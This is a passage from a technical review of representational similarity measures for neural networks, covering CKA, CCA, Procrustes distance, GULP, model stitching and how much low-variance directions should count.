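Another option is to fix each neuron's scale by a convention before comparing, such as choosing the scale that minimizes the weight decay penalty. If $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors, multiplying the first vector by $c$ and dividing the second by $c$ makes the penalty $c^2a^2 + b^2/c^2$. This is smallest when $c^2 = b/a$, which makes the two lengths equal. An analyst can rescale every neuron this way and then compute CKA.

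The balanced score avoids the conflict because it is invariant to rotations only after the scales are fixed. It uses the weights as well as the activations.

But other conventions are possible. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, point out that the noise in SGD favours a different balance, in which a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal average squared gradient norms. For a neuron that reads 100 uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and feeds a single output, with errors independent of the inputs, this makes the incoming vector ten times as long as the outgoing weight, whereas weight decay would make them equal. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation is a third convention, and the three need not give the same CKA.

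Using more inputs than neurons keeps both invariances but requires the extra data described in the previous section. One can also avoid the conflict by reading the representation at a different point in the network. Rescaling single neurons is not an exact symmetry after a GELU or in a residual stream with RMSNorm, so linear CKA satisfies the requirement from function there.

The remaining option is to interpret a CKA of 0.8 between two ReLU layers only as a description of the geometry that two particular training runs produced, and to draw no conclusions from it about the functions that the networks compute.

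### When training leaves only rotations free

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out which training pressures narrow the possible representations in a two-layer linear network, a case they could solve exactly. The network's output for an input x is $W_2W_1x$, and its hidden representation is $W_1x$. For any invertible matrix T, the weights $TW_1$ and $W_2T^{-1}$ give the same output. The hidden activity can also encode irrelevant aspects of the inputs, as long as the second layer can cancel it. To illustrate this freedom, they chose weights that solve a task about a hierarchy of items while the hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

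Adding a penalty on the squared weights removes most of this freedom. When the weights are as small as the task allows, a hidden direction that the network uses with strength s (a singular value of $W_2W_1$) contributes 2s to the penalty. Stretching that direction by a factor t in the first layer and undoing the stretch in the second raises its contribution to $s(t^2 + 1/t^2)$, which is 4.25s for a factor of two. Rotating the hidden representation and undoing the rotation in the second layer leaves the penalty unchanged. So the solutions with the smallest weights all have the same hidden representation up to a rotation or reflection.

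The table gives the four classes of solution that Braun and colleagues distinguish. All of them fit the training data equally well.

| What the solution minimises, besides the error | Freedom in the hidden representation | Noise that favours the class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | almost unlimited | none |
| The size of the overall map, $W_2W_1$ | almost unlimited | noise in the inputs |
| Hidden activations and second-layer weights | rotations and reflections | noise in the weights |
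| The weights of both layers | rotations and reflections | noise in both, if the inputs are white |

The product $W_2W_1$ is the same for every choice of T, and it alone determines how input noise affects the output and how the network performs on new data. Neither input noise nor performance on new data can therefore favour one hidden representation over another. The effect of noise in the weights does depend on T, because the hidden activations multiply noise in the second layer's weights, and the second layer's weights multiply noise in the first layer's. A network that has to tolerate such noise needs small hidden activations and small second-layer weights.

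This justifies the rotation group better than the argument from rotated training runs does, at least in linear networks, because it explains why a stretch is a real difference between trained networks and a rotation is not. But the last two classes have different geometries. Suppose a network must copy two uncorrelated inputs, one varying ten times as widely as the other. The solution with the smallest weights keeps the ratio of ten in its hidden layer, while the solution with the smallest hidden activations and second-layer weights reduces it to 3.2. Both solutions compute the same function, but no rotation maps one hidden representation onto the other. The two classes coincide when the inputs are white, meaning uncorrelated with equal variance.

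In simulations, Braun and colleagues also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. R² depended mainly on which class the two solutions belonged to, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function.

Their tests on nonlinear networks agree with the linear theory but are narrower. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. In another test, they rescaled neurons, duplicated them or added neurons with no outgoing weights, none of which changes the network's function. When they added noise to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals, although duplicated neurons held up better because their noise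 partly averaged out. The theory describes which solutions are robust but does not show whether a given training procedure finds them.

Ziyin and Chuang address that gap for deep linear networks. SGD with a finite learning rate behaves approximately as if the loss included a penalty on squared gradients, and this penalty, like weight decay, changes under a stretch but not under a rotation. Ziyin and Chuang prove that two deep linear networks with different widths and depths, trained on different invertible linear transformations of the same data, reach representations that are equal up to rotation and uniform scaling in every pair of layers. Most solutions with the same training error are not aligned in this way. The proof assumes that the network's remaining errors are independent of the inputs, and Ziyin and Chuang note that the result fails otherwise. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies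 Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports the predicted alignment in deep linear networks trained on transformed images of digits. Since weight decay and SGD noise favour different balances, a network shaped mainly by one may differ by a stretch from a network shaped mainly by the other.

### Uniform scaling, shifts and normalisation layers

Kornblith and colleagues expect a measure to ignore uniform scaling, but the training argument doesn't justify this. Multiplying the activations by ten has the same effect on gradient descent as making the next layer's starting weights ten times larger and its learning rate a hundred times larger. Under Adam, the learning rate becomes effectively ten times larger. Scaling is therefore harmless only if we treat the learning rate as adjustable. Ignoring scale also hides some changes. If a layer's activations shrink towards zero during training without changing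 shape, linear CKA between the early and late versions of that layer is 1.

Normalisation layers provide a better reason. RMSNorm and LayerNorm remove uniform scaling before the next layer reads the activations. They normalise each input separately, so in the residual stream just before the final normalisation, each input's vector could be scaled by its own factor without changing the output. Linear CKA is not invariant to this per-input scaling. In the running example, doubling only the first input's vector lowers the score against the original to 0.89.

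Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron separately over a batch of inputs. Rescaling individual neurons in the layer before it therefore doesn't change the network's function, even without a ReLU, so the three-way conflict arises there too.

A next layer with a bias can also absorb any constant shift in its input, so centring the activations is reasonable for a claim about what such a layer can compute. But gradient descent on the weights does respond to a shift. If we add 10 to neuron 1 for every input, the training step that raised the three outputs by 0.17, 0.10 and 0 instead raises them by 1.97, 1.70 and 1.40.

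## What downstream readouts can decode

The next layer may need much larger weights to compensate for an invertible linear map of its input. We could therefore also choose the group by treating two representations as alike when a readout can extract the same things from both with the same effort. The group then depends on how we measure effort.

### The cost of a linear readout

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, worked this idea out for linear readouts. Let X be a centred activation matrix with n rows, and let z be a target, a list of n numbers giving the desired output for each input. A readout with weights w produces the outputs Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

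$$\frac{1}{n} z^\top X w - \frac{1}{2} w^\top G(X)\, w, \qquad G(X) = aC + bI,$$

where $C = X^\top X/n$ is the covariance matrix of the neurons, and a and b set the prices. The first term rewards outputs that line up with the target. The second term is the cost, which has two parts:

$$w^\top G(X)\, w = \frac{a}{n}\lVert Xw \rVert^2 + b\,\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The $a$ term grows with the size of the output, like the energy a neuron spends on firing. The $b$ term grows with the size of the weights, like the resources a brain needs to maintain strong synapses. Equal and independent noise in every neuron would also justify the $b$ term, because it adds noise to the output with variance proportional to $\lVert w \rVert^2$. With $a = 1$ and $b = \lambda$, the best weights are those of ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weights.

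Setting the gradient to zero gives the best weights and their output:

$$w^* = \frac{1}{n}\, G(X)^{-1} X^\top z, \qquad Xw^* = K_X z, \qquad K_X = \frac{1}{n}\, X\, G(X)^{-1} X^\top.$$

The best output depends on the representation only through the n-by-n matrix $K_X$, so a transformation makes no difference to any readout exactly when it leaves $K_X$ unchanged.

If the weights are not penalized (b = 0), no invertible linear map A makes a difference, because the weights $A^{-1}w$ compensate for it, as before, and the objective depends only on the output. If the weights are penalized, $A^{-1}w$ still gives the same output, but its penalty is $\lVert A^{-1}w \rVert^2$, which equals $\lVert w \rVert^2$ for every w only if A is orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection.

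In the running example, the target (1, 0, −1) separates input 1 from input 3, and we can decode it from the original activations or from the copy whose neuron 2 is ten times larger. With a penalty only on the output (a = 1, b = 0), the best readout gives exactly (1, 0, −1) from both. With a penalty only on the weights (a = 0, b = 1), it gives (2.67, 0.33, −3.00) from the original and (2.67, 33.3, −36.0) from the copy. Large activations need only small weights to affect the output, so the readout from the copy mostly reflects neuron 2. Ridge regression with λ = 1 falls in between, giving (0.71, 0.06, −0.76) from the original and (0.67, 0.16, −0.83) from the copy.

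Different penalties on the readout weights lead to different invariance groups. If the penalty were the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours readouts that use few neurons, only permutations and sign flips would leave every readout's penalty unchanged. Uniform scaling changes either penalty, since doubling all activations halves the weights a readout needs. A measure has to remove scale separately, by normalising.

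### From one target to CCA and CKA

To compare two networks on one target, Harvey and colleagues take the scalar product of their best readouts, which is $z^\top K_X K_Y z$. They then average over many targets. If the entries of z are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average of $zz^\top$ is the identity matrix, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle Xw^*, Yv^* \rangle = \mathrm{Tr}(K_X K_Y), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Xw^* - Yv^* \rVert^2 = \lVert K_X - K_Y \rVert_F^2,$$

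where v* contains the best weights for Y. Familiar measures follow from particular prices.

With a = 0, $K_X$ is $XX^\top$ divided by a constant, so the average is proportional to the scalar product of the two networks' tables. Dividing out the size of each table gives linear CKA. With a = 1 and b = 0, $K_X$ is $Q_X Q_X^\top$, the projection onto the span of the neurons, so the average is $\lVert Q_Y^\top Q_X \rVert_F^2$. For layers of equal width, dividing this by the width gives the CCA score. With a = 1 and b = λ, the average squared difference is the square of GULP, a distance that Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues had introduced two years earlier.

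| What a readout pays for | a | b | Measure | Linear maps that change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of its output | 1 | 0 | CCA | all invertible ones |
| Size of its weights | 0 | any positive number | linear CKA | orthogonal maps |
| Both | 1 | λ | GULP | orthogonal maps |

CKA and GULP also ignore uniform scaling, because both normalise the activations. Raghu and colleagues favoured CCA, while Kornblith and colleagues favoured CKA. Their disagreement is therefore about whether large readout weights are a problem. Weight decay and noisy neurons are reasons to think they are, but a researcher who fits an unpenalised probe to plentiful data has no such reason.

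An average can hide large differences between tasks, so Harvey and colleagues also consider the best and worst cases, given by the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\tfrac{1}{2}(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X)$. Take again two layers of 20 neurons that share ten directions, where each layer's remaining ten directions are orthogonal to the other's. If the readout weights are unconstrained, readouts from the two layers agree perfectly on any target within the shared directions, but a readout from the second layer recovers nothing of a target that lies only in the first layer's remaining ten.

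### Procrustes distance and decoding distance

The Procrustes distance is not an average over readouts, but it limits how far two networks' readouts can differ. Let P be the Procrustes distance between $XG(X)^{-1/2}/\sqrt{n}$ and the same expression for Y, and let D² be the average squared difference between the readouts. After scaling both tables K to have trace 1, the bounds that Harvey and colleagues prove become

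$$\frac{P^4}{R} \le D^2 \le \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{R}.$$

Here $R$ is the participation ratio of $K_X - K_Y$, the square of the sum of its absolute eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It measures how many directions the difference between the tables is spread across, and it is at least 2 in this case.

When the penalty applies only to the weights, P is the ordinary normalised Procrustes distance. Between the original example and the copy with neuron 2 multiplied by ten, P is 0.735 and R is 2, so D² must lie between 0.15 and 0.93, and its actual value is 0.87.

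A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees a small decoding distance, but the converse holds only when R is small. Suppose two representations each spread their variance evenly over 25 directions and have none in common. Then R is 50 and P is 1.41, the maximum, but D² is only 0.08. The readouts are uncorrelated, and D² is small only because each has an average squared size of 0.04. Linear CKA, which divides out that size, gives 0. A small decoding distance is evidence of similarity only if it is small relative to the size of the readouts.

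### GULP and its tests

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, started from transfer learning, in which researchers fit a simple model to the representation of a trained network. They fit a ridge regression to each of two representations for the same task and measure how much the predictions differ. GULP is the largest such gap over all tasks of bounded size:

$$d_\lambda(\phi,\psi) = \sup_{\lVert \eta \rVert \le 1} \Big( \mathbb{E}\,\big(\beta_\lambda^\top \phi(x) - \gamma_\lambda^\top \psi(x)\big)^2 \Big)^{1/2}.$$

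Here φ and ψ are the two representations, η is the function to learn, and $\beta_\lambda$ and $\gamma_\lambda$ are the ridge weights for φ and ψ. Boix-Adserà and colleagues actually compute GULP as the average from the previous derivation, which sums the squared gaps over a full set of independent tasks. GULP is therefore an upper limit on the gap for any bounded task, and it exceeds the largest gap whenever the representations differ on more than one of the independent tasks.

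They prove that, for any λ above zero, the distance is zero exactly when an orthogonal map relates the two normalised representations. At λ = 0, it is zero exactly when an invertible linear map relates them. The invariance group changes abruptly at λ = 0, but the distance changes gradually as λ falls towards zero, because a small penalty matters only for low-variance directions.

The choice of λ affected which properties of the networks the distance reflected. Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared 400 fully connected networks with one to ten hidden layers and widths from 100 to 1,000, all trained on handwritten digits. With λ at one millionth, the distance mostly arranged the networks by the rank of their activation matrices, which CCA also tends to measure. With λ at 0.01, it grouped them by depth.

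They then tested whether GULP predicts differences between actual readouts. They assigned random numbers to 5,000 images, fitted a ridge regression to those numbers from each of 37 pretrained image classifiers, and compared the predictions for 3,000 other images across all 666 pairs of classifiers. At every penalty they tried, GULP with the same penalty ranked the pairs by how much their predictions differed more accurately than CCA or CKA did. This mainly confirms the mathematics, because the theory averages over the same kind of random targets.

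Predicting people's ages from photographs of their faces was a harder test. GULP with the matching penalty clearly beat the older measures when λ was 1 or one millionth. At the two penalties in between, GULP did best with λ = 0.01, performing about as well as CKA and Procrustes distance.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues changed the readout to logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a sigmoid to predict a probability, and fitted it to random labels of 0 or 1, one per image. GULP then predicted differences between readouts no better than the older measures did.

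This failure affects how much weight GULP gives each difference, not which transformations leave it unchanged. The earlier argument still applies to a logistic readout, which also begins with a weighted sum. Refitting the readout without a penalty gives the same predictions after any invertible linear map of the representation, while with a ridge penalty this is true only for orthogonal maps. The same holds for a multilayer network if the penalty on its first layer depends only on the sum of the squared weights. The argument for an invariance group therefore holds for more kinds of readout than the argument for any particular score.

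Readouts that don't begin with a weighted sum can have different invariance groups. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the most similar known inputs, so it ignores any change that preserves the order of neighbours. If a readout could be any function, however complex, it could undo every invertible map, and almost no difference between representations would count.

The type of readout also matters in real data. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) compared two samples of neurons recorded in mouse visual cortex, one spread across the whole population and the other drawn from a few groups of similarly responding neurons. Measures based on correlations stayed near their maximum for both samples. But for responses to gratings, a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy was 0.80 with the spread-out sample and 0.20 with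 the other.

### Which tasks count

The average over targets treats every task on the n inputs as equally likely, so a task that singles out one photograph counts as much as one that separates dogs from ships. It also gives unrelated targets to two nearly identical photographs of a dog, which real tasks rarely do.

Even in the small example, the choice of target greatly affects how similar the two networks' readouts are. The comparison again uses the copy whose neuron 2 is ten times larger and a penalty on the weights alone. For the target (2, −1, −1), which separates input 1 from the others, the readouts are identical. For the target (4, −5, 1), the cosine between them is 0.02. Linear CKA summarizes all such targets in one score, 0.49. A narrower set of tasks can enlarge the invariance group, because rescaling neuron 2 would make no difference if (2, −1, −1) were the only task that mattered.

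Klabunde and colleagues describe how moving a single input's activation vector far away in one of two identical representations can reduce the linear CKA between them almost to zero. That input then accounts for nearly all the variance in the altered copy, so almost every readout with small weights mainly distinguishes it from the other inputs. A linear readout can still separate the classes as well as before, so someone who cares only about the classes would call the two copies the same.

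Harvey and colleagues also allow other targets $z$, for which the average agreement becomes $\mathrm{Tr}(K_X K_z K_Y)$, where $K_z$ is the average of $zz^\top$. They suggest options such as drawing targets that vary smoothly across similar inputs, but leave this for future work. To use the formula, the analyst has to supply a list of plausible tasks or a notion of similar inputs from outside the representations.

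In tests on language models, the best penalty λ for GULP depended on the task. Boix-Adserà and colleagues reran a benchmark by Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, which checks whether a similarity measure tracks differences in what networks can do. For ten BERT models trained from different random starting weights, GULP with a large λ best predicted how well probes on their layers did at two language tasks. For 50 BERT models whose last training stage used different random seeds, CCA, Procrustes distance and GULP with a small λ best predicted how well the models handled sentences built to defeat a common shortcut. On two other stress tests, no measure correlated strongly with accuracy.

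### Information that a network holds but does not use

Being able to decode information from a layer doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose two networks share the activations of the running example, but the next layer of the first adds the two neurons while the next layer of the second reads only neuron 1. These next layers output 5, 4 and 0 in the first network and 4, 2 and 0 in the second. Every measure gives the two hidden layers a perfect score because their activation matrices are identical. The second network never uses neuron 2, though a probe could easily read it.

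Harvey and colleagues call decoding accuracy a proxy for function, perhaps an imperfect one. They also cite recurrent networks that solved the same task with similar dynamics but different representational geometries. Networks can therefore function similarly with different geometries, or function differently with similar ones.

Bertram and colleagues produced the first kind of mismatch deliberately. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, with 20 random seeds per condition. In one condition they added a training loss that pulled together neurons that preferred the same digit, so that each neuron specialised more. Accuracy stayed near 98.5%. CKA with the ordinary networks was 0.976 in both conditions. There was also no statistically significant change in Procrustes R² or in representational similarity analysis, which correlates two networks' tables of distances between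 inputs.

The networks still worked differently. The specialised ones used more separate sets of neurons for different digits, according to a gradient-based estimate of each neuron's contribution. They averaged 28% accuracy on strongly blurred images, compared with 32% for the ordinary networks.

Part of this result follows from the choice of group, because specialisation is a property of single neurons and a rotation-invariant measure cannot detect it. The difference in accuracy on blurred images, though small, is a bigger problem for the decoding approach because it is a difference in behaviour. The estimates of each neuron's contribution are weaker evidence about what information the network uses, since Bertram and colleagues did not remove any decoded information to see what the network would do without it.

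Ablation removes part of a network, such as a set of neurons, and measures the effect. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) used ablation to test similarity measures, and they recommend that interpretability methods rely on measures tested this way. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Hayne's group found that Procrustes distance and CKA tracked functional similarity better than measures based on CCA. This is only indirect evidence for choosing the orthogonal maps over the larger group. CCA also differs from the other two in how much weight it gives to low-variance directions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the group.

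### Stitching: a trained network as the readout

Model stitching avoids some of these problems because the readout is the later layers of a real trained network, called the receiver. This readout is nonlinear and already fixed, and it uses whatever features it learned in training. Only the layer connecting the two networks, usually linear, is new. Researchers usually train this layer on the task's labels and call the networks compatible if the combination is at least as accurate as the receiver.

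*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that high alignment between two networks' matrices of inner products can limit the error of a stitched model on new data. But researchers usually want to make the reverse inference, from successful stitching to similar representations.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested that inference in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They gave each digit class in a set of handwritten digits its own background colour, so the images could be classified by colour or by shape. To produce networks that relied on only one cue, they trained some on images with random colours and others on images with random digits. They then stitched the early layers of each into a receiver that relied on shape, and trained and tested the connecting layer on images where the two cues agreed. The colour network was compatible with the shape network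 at all five places they tried.

The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched a network trained on plain patches of colour into a receiver trained on grey digits, using only colour patches to train and test the stitch. The stitched network had to assign each colour to the receiver's output for one digit, and it reached 100% accuracy at every layer. The receiver's own accuracy on digits was 99.0%.

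Smith and colleagues again achieved full compatibility using random noise. They generated ten random vectors, one per class, added noise to each to make thousands of samples, and used these in place of a network's activations. With a receiver trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest layers, 97% at the next, and 100% at every later layer, above the receiver's own accuracy of 76%.

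Smith and colleagues think that stitching succeeded because the activations formed well-separated clusters, whatever information had produced them. When they added more noise and the clusters began to overlap, stitching accuracy fell. This is a version of the problem of having more neurons than inputs. If each class forms a tight cluster, ten classes behave like ten inputs however many images the researcher uses, and a connecting layer can move the clusters to wherever the receiving network needs them.

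Smith and colleagues showed the same thing with a single network. They stitched it to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that the correct answer for an image of a 7 was 8. The stitch succeeded, especially at the later layers. The early layers still represented a 7, and the connecting layer mapped that representation to one that the later layers classify as an 8.

Several of these experiments depart from the usual procedure, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, because the stitch learns a task that the receiver was never trained on. The first colour experiment is the closest to ordinary practice, since both networks could already classify the images used for the stitch. However, shape information may have leaked in that experiment, a possibility that the later ones exclude. Together, the experiments show that success on a classification task is weak evidence that two networks represent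 the same information.

Stitching does not always succeed. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, which pushed it to rely on shape. When Smith and colleagues stitched its early layers into an ordinary ImageNet network, the combination reached at most 49% accuracy, compared with 76% for the ordinary network alone. They suspect that the altered pictures are harder to classify and therefore form looser clusters. A failure is hard to interpret because training the connecting layer may not find a good map even if one exists.

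The results also weaken the claim by Bansal and colleagues that stitching can show which of two representations is better. Stitching the colour network into the shape network gave higher accuracy than the shape network had alone, which by their criterion would make the colour representation better. But at some layers, stitching the shape network into the colour network also beat the colour network alone. Even stitching a network to itself raised its accuracy, so the connecting layer was doing some of the classification. *Model Stitching* (2022) had already pointed to a problem by connecting late layers of one small image network to much earlier layers of another and still reaching high accuracy.

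One response is to change what the connecting layer has to match. Direct matching fits one network's activations to the other's on the same inputs, without labels. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that matching outputs is too forgiving, because the connecting layer can exploit quirks in how the receiver makes decisions. It finds direct matching too strict, because it also penalises differences that the receiver's later layers would ignore. It proposes training the connecting layer so that the receiver's later layers, up to the one before the output, behave as they do in the intact receiver.

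Another response is to restrict the map. Godfrey and colleagues allowed only permutations with scaling, which leaves much less room to rearrange clusters. Comparing individual images would be more informative than class accuracy, because there is little reason to expect the colour network and the shape network to represent the same images within a class as similar. Testing on images in which the colour and the digit conflict should also separate the two networks, because the right answer then depends on which cue a network uses.

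## Whether low-variance directions should count

Linear CKA corresponds to a readout with a penalty on its weights, and CCA to a readout without one. The two measures differ in their invariance groups and in how much they count low-variance directions. These are separate choices, because the group determines which differences between two representations the measure ignores, and the weighting of directions determines how much the remaining differences count.

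### One group, several weightings

Suppose each of two networks has a layer with two uncorrelated directions, one of variance 100 and one of variance 1. If the networks have identical activations along the strong direction for every input, but uncorrelated activations along the weak one, linear CKA is 0.9999. If the weak direction matches and the strong one doesn't, linear CKA is 0.0001. Mean squared CCA is 0.5 in both cases, because one of the two directions matches.

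In examples like this, where a shared direction has the same variance in both networks and all other directions are uncorrelated, the common measures reduce to a weighted fraction:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{shared}} w_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} w_i}.$$

Each measure has its own rule for setting the weight $w_i$ from the variance $v_i$ of direction $i$. For the Procrustes distance $d$ between normalised representations, the fraction is $s$, where $d^2 = 2 - 2s$.

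| Measure | Weight of a direction | Only the strong direction shared | Only the weak direction shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | $v^2$ | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Procrustes (s) | $v$ | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Ridge readouts, penalty λ = 1 | $(v/(v+\lambda))^2$ | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Mean squared CCA | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ridge penalty derived earlier for a readout moves the score between the extremes. A penalty of 0.01 gives 0.505 and 0.495, and a penalty of 100 gives 0.9996 and 0.0004. Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA is CCA with each pair of directions weighted by its variances, and noted that other weightings might suit some purposes better.

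Linear CKA and the normalised Procrustes distance have the same invariance group, yet they can disagree. For example, two layers might each have one direction of variance 100 and a hundred directions of variance 1, so that the strong direction has half the total variance. Their CKA is 0.99 if they share only the strong direction and 0.01 if they share only the weak ones, but their Procrustes distance is 1.0 in both cases.

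Both measures give a perfect score to exactly the same pairs, so the weighting matters only for partial matches. But almost every pair of separately trained networks is a partial match.

A similarity measure that is invariant to every invertible linear map of both representations cannot weight directions by variance, because such a map can give any direction any variance. A researcher who wants low-variance directions to count for less must give up this invariance or take the weights from somewhere other than the activations.

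### The case for discounting weak directions

Kornblith and colleagues argue that the scale of a direction is both reproducible and useful. When they plotted the CIFAR-10 test images on a layer's first two principal components, the plots looked similar for two networks trained from different random starting weights. Distances between inputs depend mostly on the large components, so they are also similar across networks. They are also meaningful, since image-generation methods such as style transfer work by matching them. In the last pooling layer, which has 64 neurons, two networks agreed on only about ten directions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

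"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" compared ten convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights, testing whether each layer of one network was most similar to the corresponding layer of another. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression and 10.6% with mean squared CCA. SVCCA, which gives equal weight to the directions it keeps, reached 15.1% at best.

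The weighting may not explain all of this gap, because having more neurons than images also inflates CCA. In translation transformers, where this problem is smaller, every measure did reasonably well on the same test, and mean squared CCA did slightly better than most others.

Language models gave a similar result to the convolutional networks. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) compared BERT models pretrained from different random seeds. They used PWCCA, a variant of CCA that gives more weight to correlations that account for more of a layer's activity. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of a second model than from any other layer of its own network. CKA could distinguish the second model's layer 7 from the first model's layers 4 and 10. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialisation adds noise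 mainly to the unimportant components, and that CCA gives this noise too much weight.

However, the strong directions of two networks can also agree because of the inputs, even if the networks didn't learn the same thing. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two essentially random networks, each by adding large random noise to every weight of the same pretrained image classifier. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99, while those of the pretrained classifier and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95. Images with similar pixels stay similar after one layer with almost any weights, so the largest directions match.

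Cui and colleagues corrected CKA by first subtracting, from each network's table of scalar products, the best-fitting multiple of the input images' own table. The score fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. Rotations and uniform scaling still leave the corrected measure unchanged, so the correction changes which representations count as similar but not the invariance group.

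### What weak directions can carry

The next layer can amplify a low-variance direction. If the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, weights of 0.1 and 1 give the two directions an equal effect on the next layer's input. So variance is a poor guide to importance unless the next layer's weights on the directions are roughly equal.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small fully connected network on lists of 32 binary inputs to report two features through separate outputs. The two features were equally important by design. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, including on held-out data, but in its last hidden layer the easy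 feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%.

The network still used its weak representation of the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature, and added or subtracted multiples of it. For either feature, they could flip the network's answer on every test input without changing its answers about the other feature. The hard feature needed smaller changes. When they kept only the layer's top two principal components, the network still had perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

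A hard feature gets much less variance than an equally useful easy one, partly because of the order in which the network learns them. The network learns the easy feature almost at once, and that feature's variance keeps growing long after the network has mastered it. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance but did not close it.

The gap also arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. To decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can combine "at least one" with "not both", or it can detect "only the first" and "only the second" separately. No linear map turns one of these representations into the other. Lampinen and colleagues therefore counted all the variance that any pattern of the four relevant inputs could explain, instead of only the variance tied to the final answer. When they used this count and trained the hard feature first,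 the gap disappeared.

Small components that don't recur across training runs aren't necessarily noise. Two networks may compute the same hard feature in forms that don't match, and then each network's version will look like noise when compared with the other's.

Rare features also explain little variance. When Lampinen and colleagues made one feature of each difficulty present in 50% of the data and another in 10%, the rarer features explained less variance, although the network learned them all. This is partly arithmetic, because a feature that shifts the activations by a fixed vector on a fraction q of the inputs adds variance proportional to q(1 − q). For the same shift, q(1 − q) is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. A feature present in one input in a thousand therefore barely affects CKA, even if the network represents it as strongly as any other when it occurs.

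The effect on comparisons between networks can be large. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features and compared the networks with representational similarity analysis. Two networks that both computed hard features were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy ones. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance gave a similar pattern.

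Simpler features don't always account for more of the variance. Convolutional networks without skip connections represented an object's colour, the easiest feature to learn, most strongly. Residual networks trained on the same pictures represented shape, the hardest, most strongly, but this order reversed when the pictures contained three objects. Small networks trained to convergence with Adam and moderate dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one. So one can't correct for the bias by assuming that low-variance directions encode the complex features.

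Even if some low-variance directions matter, that doesn't justify weighting all directions equally. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Representation biases* that ignoring variance "would simply introduce another large bias", because many components are just noise. Their network has two outputs, so at most two directions of its last hidden layer can affect them. If such a layer had 100 neurons, CCA would put at least 98% of its weight on directions that don't affect the output.

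Variance also affects what a new layer learns from a representation. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of the network's representation, with labels that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well. When both features predicted the label reliably, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Weighting directions by variance therefore describes this learning more accurately than weighting them equally, which is consistent with the earlier argument from gradient descent.

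### Deleting principal components

Ding and colleagues tested the weightings by deleting principal components from the last layer of BERT, which has 768 neurons, starting with those of lowest variance. At each stage they fitted a linear probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and computed the distance between the truncated layer and the original. They counted a deletion as detectable once this distance exceeded the average distance between two BERT models trained from different seeds.

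| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Chance accuracy is 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA detected the damage, when about 23 components were left.

CKA is less sensitive than Procrustes distance to deleting low-variance directions because it weights each direction by the square of its variance $v$. After a deletion, the CKA between the original and the truncated layer is the square root of the fraction of $\sum v^2$ that remains, while the Procrustes distance depends on the fraction of $\sum v$ that remains. In the layer with one direction of variance 100 and a hundred of variance 1, deleting all the weak directions gives a CKA of 0.995 but a Procrustes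 distance of 0.77.

Their second test covered more kinds of difference. They collected sets of representations, used the most accurate one in each set as a reference, and checked whether representations further from the reference under a given measure also differed more from it in accuracy. The scores are rank correlations between distance and accuracy difference, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly.

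| What differs between the representations | How accuracy is measured | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
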